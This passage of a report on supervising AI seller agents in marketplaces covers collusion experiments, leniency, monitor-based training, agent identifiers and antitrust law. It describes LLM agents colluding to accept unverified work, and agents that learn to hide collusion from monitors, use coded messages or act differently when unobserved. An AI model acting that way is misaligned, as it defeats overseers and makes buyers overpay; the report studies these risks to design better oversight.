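| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming the violation in the audit message made a large difference only for GPT-6-Luna. The penalty may have been too small. It was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so it cancelled the reward for accepting good work but didn't make accepting it worse than rejecting it.

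Replacing one of the two agents only partly stopped the collusion. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, newcomers also learned to accept unverified work. Collusion appeared within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one experienced colluder, compared with 4 of 15 with two fresh agents. Using a different model for the newcomer didn't reliably prevent collusion, which returned in 69 of 90 such runs.

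Removing the cause worked better. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and made one agent's checks faulty, experienced colluders accepted the faulty checks in only 2 of 135 cases, and fresh agents never did. This collusion was quite different from price fixing, because the agents had broken a rule they couldn't follow without rejecting everything. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but neither gave a usable test because fresh agents didn't start out competitive.

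The result is still a good reason to look for a broken rule before punishing any agent. If buyers in the invented marketplace leave hours idle because they cannot return them, adding a return button may work better than a fine. Wiping the buyers' memories would be a poor substitute, because it would erase useful knowledge and leave the incentive in place.

### Immunity for the first agent to report

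Competition authorities often offer leniency, either immunity or a smaller fine, to a cartel member that reports the others. Idowu and colleagues give the example of MAN, a truck manufacturer that avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European truck cartel it belonged to. They propose a similar rule for AI agents, in which the first to report benefits most.

Suppose two sellers each gain $600 from colluding and face a $1,000 fine if the supervisor catches them, which happens 45% of the time. If both stay silent, each has an expected gain of $600 − 0.45 × $1,000 = $150. If one reports and keeps its gain without paying a fine, it has $600, and the other is fined and left with $600 − $1,000 = −$400. Both sellers therefore have a reason to report first.

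In the same example, agents could exploit the rule by colluding, then taking turns to report and keep the $600. Requiring the reporting seller to repay its gain would remove that profit but also weaken the incentive to report. The seller would end up with $0 for reporting, less than the $150 it expects if both stay silent. Reporting would then be the better choice only if the seller thought the other was more than 27% likely to report first.

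Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that rewards a price cut instead of a confession. The marketplace promises extra revenue to the first seller that drops below the high price, but pays only if the other sellers punish it by cutting their own prices. In theory, the promise encourages every seller to cut its price early, so the marketplace never has to pay.

No known experiment has offered leniency to AI agents. The main difficulty with leniency is that agents could falsely report competitors, and a supervisor may be unable to check a report that cites no independent records. Agents that collude tacitly may also have nothing to confess, because they may not represent what they are doing as collusion. A fair test would include honest agents that could gain from accusing a rival, and would count both true and false reports.

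### Using the supervisor's score as a training reward

If a supervisor can score collusion, developers may want to train agents to get lower scores. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues have suggested, but not yet tested, a version of this called Reinforcement Learning through Institutional Feedback. Agents would learn from the warnings, fines and recoveries that a system of published rules produces, for example by maximising profit after penalties.

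One objection to penalising agents in training when the monitor flags them is that they can avoid flags either by stopping the behaviour or by making it harder to recognise. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from colluding and loses 20 if it is flagged. If the monitor flags open collusion 80% of the time, open collusion earns 10 − 16 = −6 points on average, so training discourages it. If the monitor flags a hidden form only 10% of the time, that form earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, compared with 0 for honest behaviour. Training would then strengthen the hidden form, and the supervisor would flag less collusion while buyers continued to overpay.

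As described earlier, Anderson raises the same objection to language-model graders. He adds that agents might eventually develop coded messages that no monitor can read, and might learn to avoid monitors even if developers never train directly against those monitors. He gives no measurements to support these arguments, and no one knows how quickly agents in a real marketplace would learn to hide their behavior in these ways.

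Developers can keep the signals for training and evaluation apart by training agents with one monitor and testing them with another that has no influence on the reward. If the first monitor's alarms fell by 90% but the second's stayed the same, the developers would have good reason to think that the agents had learned to hide their behavior from the first monitor. Separate teams should run the two monitors.

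I think this separation is worth having, but it is hard to maintain. If developers train ten versions of an agent and release the one with the lowest score on the second monitor, that monitor has influenced which behaviour gets released. The two monitors may also miss the same problems, so the evaluation should include direct measures of harm, such as the prices buyers pay and the hours that go unused while others wait. Even without further training, agents can adapt to a supervisor if they see its responses, as the GPT-5.4 mini sellers did when they priced just under the cap.

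## Oversight of markets whose agents have many owners

Most of the tests described so far need one operator that can read every agent's records and stop any agent that misbehaves. When the agents belong to different companies, nobody can do either. Reid and colleagues call the usual arrangement federated governance, where several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept its rules, but each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, agents may meet without shared rules.

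Separate ownership does not prevent coordination. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate, yet margins then rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, lists this research among only a few real-world studies that support concern about algorithmic collusion.

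### What each party can see and do

Suppose each of the five sellers of fast hours in the invented marketplace belongs to a different company. An hour costs $12 to provide, and all five charge $18. Sellers 1, 2 and 4 rent a closed model from one provider, while sellers 3 and 5 run open-weight models on their own servers.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Posted prices, orders and messages on its own platform | Prompts, reasoning traces, activations and deals made elsewhere | Change the rules, screen all sellers, suspend an agent from this market |
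| Each seller | Its own agent's prompt, records and private deals, and rivals' posted prices | Rivals' costs, prompts and private deals | Rewrite the prompt, change the model, withdraw the agent |
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs and activations of sellers 1, 2 and 4, if its contracts allow it to look | The agents of sellers 3 and 5 | Change the model or cut off a customer |
| Competition authority | Public prices, complaints and any records it can legally demand | Records that nobody kept | Investigate, fine companies, require changes |

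None of the four can run all the tests. A seller can't run the joint tests because it has only its own agent's history. The marketplace can compare prices, but it can't copy all five agents to see how they would respond to a price cut. The provider could run an activation probe on three of the agents, but it would be examining the confidential instructions of three competitors and would miss the other two.

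The power to stop agents is just as divided. The marketplace can suspend all five agents, but they can keep trading elsewhere. The provider can cut off only three. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across platforms. No standards body has brought operators together to arrange a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

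### Bargains that leave no public price

Agents that bargain privately may leave no evidence for the marketplace to test. The payments news site PYMNTS summarises an article that gives the example of agents negotiating over the last seat on a flight. The agents could reach a cartel-like outcome through exchanges that are unrecorded and perhaps unreadable to people. Sellers that post prices, by contrast, leave evidence that authorities can audit.

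Private deals can make the result of a price test too high or too low. Suppose the five sellers post $18 but sell 60% of their hours privately at $13. Buyers pay $15 on average, so the true price index is 0.38, but the index calculated from posted prices is 0.75. If the sellers instead post $13, sell 20% of their hours at that price and sell the rest privately at $18, buyers pay $17 on average. The true index is then 0.63, but the index calculated from posted prices is 0.13.

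The marketplace could require both sides to record the price, quantity and parties of every deal in fixed fields, even if nobody can interpret the negotiation. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant cryptographically sign its own records and add them to a shared log that reveals any later alteration. A signature prevents the signer from changing its account later, but doesn't prove that the record is true. If seller 2 reports a sale at $13 and buyer 7 reports paying $18 for the same deal, the marketplace can detect the conflict. If neither reports the deal, the marketplace would need other evidence, such as computing hours delivered without a matching sale.

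### Requiring owners to monitor and report

Much of the evidence never reaches the marketplace, so Reid and colleagues want its terms to require owners to monitor their own agents and share the results. Owners would review messages and reasoning traces, and test whether an agent behaves differently when told in its prompt that nobody is watching. The requirement has to apply to every owner because collusion usually benefits the owner whose agent takes part.

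They illustrate this with a hypothetical online marketplace where each seller's agent works out that rivals will match any price cut and often follow a price rise. The owners find this logic in the agents' reasoning traces, inform the marketplace and withdraw their agents. Expecting owners to find it is optimistic, because even an accurate trace may not reveal collusion. As a second safeguard in the example, the marketplace itself detects the matching price rises.

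An owner also has a financial reason to keep quiet. In an invented market where the price is $18, each seller earns a profit of $600 a day. If a report would end the high price and reduce that profit to zero, staying silent for another 90 days is worth $54,000. If the marketplace has a 20% chance of discovering the omission, the penalty must be at least $270,000 to remove the advantage of silence.

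Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive, so careless ones may win their customers. They suggest safety certificates that let careful sellers charge more. They concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance, which would also make the certificates hard to price.

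### Screening the whole market and suspending agents

A marketplace can screen everyone's prices without waiting for owners to report. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes three levels of oversight. AI supervisors watch transactions and flag anomalies, a second automated system places temporary holds and gathers evidence, and people decide the most complex or serious cases. Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, automatic measures that range from raising transaction costs for a few agents to pausing nearly all activity.

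Automatic suspension may hurt the buyers it is meant to protect. Each of the five invented sellers can supply at most 200 fast hours a day. If the marketplace suspends three of them for matching prices, the other two can supply only 400 hours a day. Buyers want exactly 400 hours at $20, so the price could rise from $18 to $20 even if the remaining sellers compete. The marketplace could instead hold the flagged sellers' next price increases for review, which would keep all the hours on sale.

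Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both recommend keeping the triggers secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. As with hidden penalties, secrecy makes suspensions harder to contest. One compromise would be to publish the rule and the evidence behind each suspension, but keep the exact threshold from sellers and have an independent reviewer check that threshold.

### Identifiers for agents that can be copied

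A developer can easily replace a sanctioned agent. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed, to escape the bad record. No accepted standard exists for when a modified agent counts as a new one.

The marketplace can avoid that question by attaching the record to the owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable identifier, which must be linked to the owner's verified legal identity before the agent may trade. The same requirement would apply to any agent that it helps create. If seller 3's owner replaced a suspended agent, the new agent would inherit the suspension. An owner could still evade the suspension by registering a new company, so the marketplace would need to know who controls each company.

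Identifiers also help reveal one owner posing as many. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per owner. If one company secretly ran all five invented sellers, buyers would face a monopoly that looked like five competitors, and fining the sellers for colluding would not address their common ownership.

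A single marketplace can issue its own identifiers, but agents also need identifiers that work elsewhere. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards exist but no widely trusted issuer does. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Identifiers are also hard to withdraw because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might accept them. Identifiers that expire quickly would reduce this problem, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

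A deposit lets the marketplace penalise an agent even if it disappears. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put up a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malicious or negligent behaviour. Suppose a test for collusion needs 14 days of prices, and a colluding seller gains $600 a day, or $8,400 in total. If the test catches 45% of colluding sellers, the stake must be at least $8,400 / 0.45 ≈ $18,667 to make collusion unprofitable, ignoring false alarms. A small new seller may be unable to afford that, and keeping new sellers out can make collusion easier. The rules would also have to cover tacit collusion explicitly, as it may be neither malicious nor negligent.

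### Who answers for conduct that nobody instructed

An owner's ordinary instructions to its agent may contribute to collusion. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) report an experiment on rental pricing in which prompts that emphasised efficiency could speed up tacit collusion. They want companies to disclose their prompts, because rules that cover only code and data may miss the cause. Disclosure would help investigators, but they could learn little from a prompt such as "maximise profit" about whether the owner expected collusion.

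*Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible causes of harm, including a flawed underlying model, bad input data, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, and behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. Who is liable could depend on the cause, which may not be possible to establish. For groups of agents, the paper suggests borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm responsible without identifying an individual employee at fault.

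The analogy between a group of agents and a company works better for a team than for rivals. A company has its own assets and directors, but five competing sellers have no common fund from which to pay a fine. If the marketplace divided a $50,000 fine equally, a seller that merely followed the others' prices would pay as much as one that punished every price cut.

Holding each owner responsible for its own agent is simpler. The European Commission takes this approach in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's direction or control, and the firm cannot escape liability by blaming the algorithm. This settles who is responsible for the agent's conduct, but a court must still decide whether that conduct was illegal.

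### How the law separates agreement from parallel prices

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a case under it requires an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that plaintiffs who allege parallel conduct must also allege facts that suggest an agreement.

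European Union law applies somewhat more broadly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Firms may still adapt to what they see their competitors do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. In the United Kingdom, Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 makes a similar distinction.

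If the five invented sellers' agents exchanged messages and settled on a minimum price of $18, their owners would be at serious legal risk in all three places. If the agents only watched one another's posted prices, the same $18 would probably be lawful under these rules, even if every agent habitually copied its rivals, unless the owners had arranged the copying together. The Competition and Markets Authority says that advanced AI told to maximise profits may learn to reach coordinated outcomes even when no human intends to collude, and these rules handle that situation least well.

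A message sent through the marketplace could be enough to create liability. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a notice that capped their online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the notice could be presumed to have taken part unless, for example, they publicly objected or reported it. The court added that sending the notice did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. It is unclear how this applies when an agent reads a notice and no employee does. Reid and colleagues note that many legal regimes rest on general principles, and that nobody has yet worked out how these apply to agents.

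Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if some feature of it harms competition, even if nobody has broken the law. This power suits tacit collusion between AI agents better than a search for an agreement does, but an investigation takes far longer than the agents take to set prices.

### What recent rules require

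New rules in the United States mostly address pricing tools that competitors share. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such a tool as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A New York law in force since December 2025 restricts software that coordinates rents between landlords.

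In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and it would have to accept a monitor.

These measures would only partly cover the invented sellers. Sellers 1, 2 and 4 share a model that reads rivals' prices. That model might count as a common pricing tool in California, but using it would still be lawful without an agreement or coercion. Five separately built agents that learned to match prices would not share a tool. The EU and the UK have relied mainly on their general competition laws.

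### Whether an alarm could serve as evidence

A supervisor's alarm is more useful for starting an investigation than for proving a case. Under the *Wood Pulp* test, for example, an authority with only an alarm for matching prices would have to rule out explanations such as shared costs or a shared model. An alarm from a monitor that is wrong two times out of three can't rule these out. The records that triggered the alarm may be much stronger evidence, especially if they include a message about a minimum price followed by matching price rises.

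Courts may also want to know how the monitor works. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment, which would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. A supervisor with a known false-alarm rate and a repeatable calculation would meet those standards more easily than an LLM judge that gives a different score each time.

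An alarm might matter more as evidence of what an owner knew. If the marketplace warns seller 2's owner that its agent appears to be retaliating against price cuts, and the owner leaves it running, the owner can hardly claim later that they didn't know. *Eturas* suggests that the marketplace should record that the owner received the warning. But some owners may monitor less if they expect an authority to use their monitoring records against them, so reporting duties would work better alongside reduced penalties for prompt reports.

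### Central supervision or market rules

The main argument for a central supervisor is that it can see patterns across owners. Reid and colleagues recommend marketplace-wide monitoring because individual participants often cannot see group failures. Tomašev and colleagues also support monitoring, but warn that powerful companies, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and disable it or turn it against others. They treat market design as the first layer of defence.

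A marketplace may be able to make collusion unprofitable without identifying anyone by changing what sellers can see. In the earlier example, a seller that cut its price from $18 to $16 for a day ended up $160 worse off after its rivals responded. If the marketplace reveals prices only once a week, the seller can keep the lower price for seven days and gain $1,400. The same response would still cost it $360, leaving it $1,040 better off. This works only if rivals can't infer the cut from their own falling sales or see it through a buyer account they control.

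Idowu and colleagues describe measures against collusion in human markets. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others without immediate detection. Encouraging new sellers can also help. Three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, then launched cheaper brands of their own.

Market rules are hard to get right, however. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who studies pricing algorithms, says "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". The evidence on hiding prices from language-model agents is mixed. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding past prices from one of two sellers reduced their markup, but in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, some agents that could see rivals' prices still competed fully.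 Idowu and colleagues say that restricting communication can also obstruct useful cooperation and make it harder for agents to report collusion.

Critics of shared surveillance worry about who will read the records, because private deals can reveal a seller's costs and customers, and prompts can reveal its strategy. Even if nobody steals this information, sharing it can help sellers collude, since they need to know when one of them has cut its price. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping companies that publicly announced future price increases. In 2016 the European Commission had them stop publishing price intentions that they weren't bound to follow. A supervisor that alerted every seller to unusual price cuts would create the same problem, so its reports should go to the marketplace and the authority, never to rivals.

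Cryptography can reduce the exposure. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A buyer could prove that it has enough money for an order without disclosing its budget. But a seller's proof about its own records can't show whether those records move together with a rival's, so testing for collusion requires either an independent body that holds both sets of records or a way to analyze them together while they stay encrypted. The paper also praises proofs that make an agent's transactions hard to link over time, which protect privacy but would prevent a supervisor from following one seller's prices for 14 days.

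Both papers led by Tomašev propose combining the two approaches. Many of the measures remain undeveloped, and *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small supervised pilots before wider use. A useful pilot would recruit sellers with separate owners and divide them among markets that use central screening, delayed prices, both or neither. It would then compare what buyers pay in each type of market.
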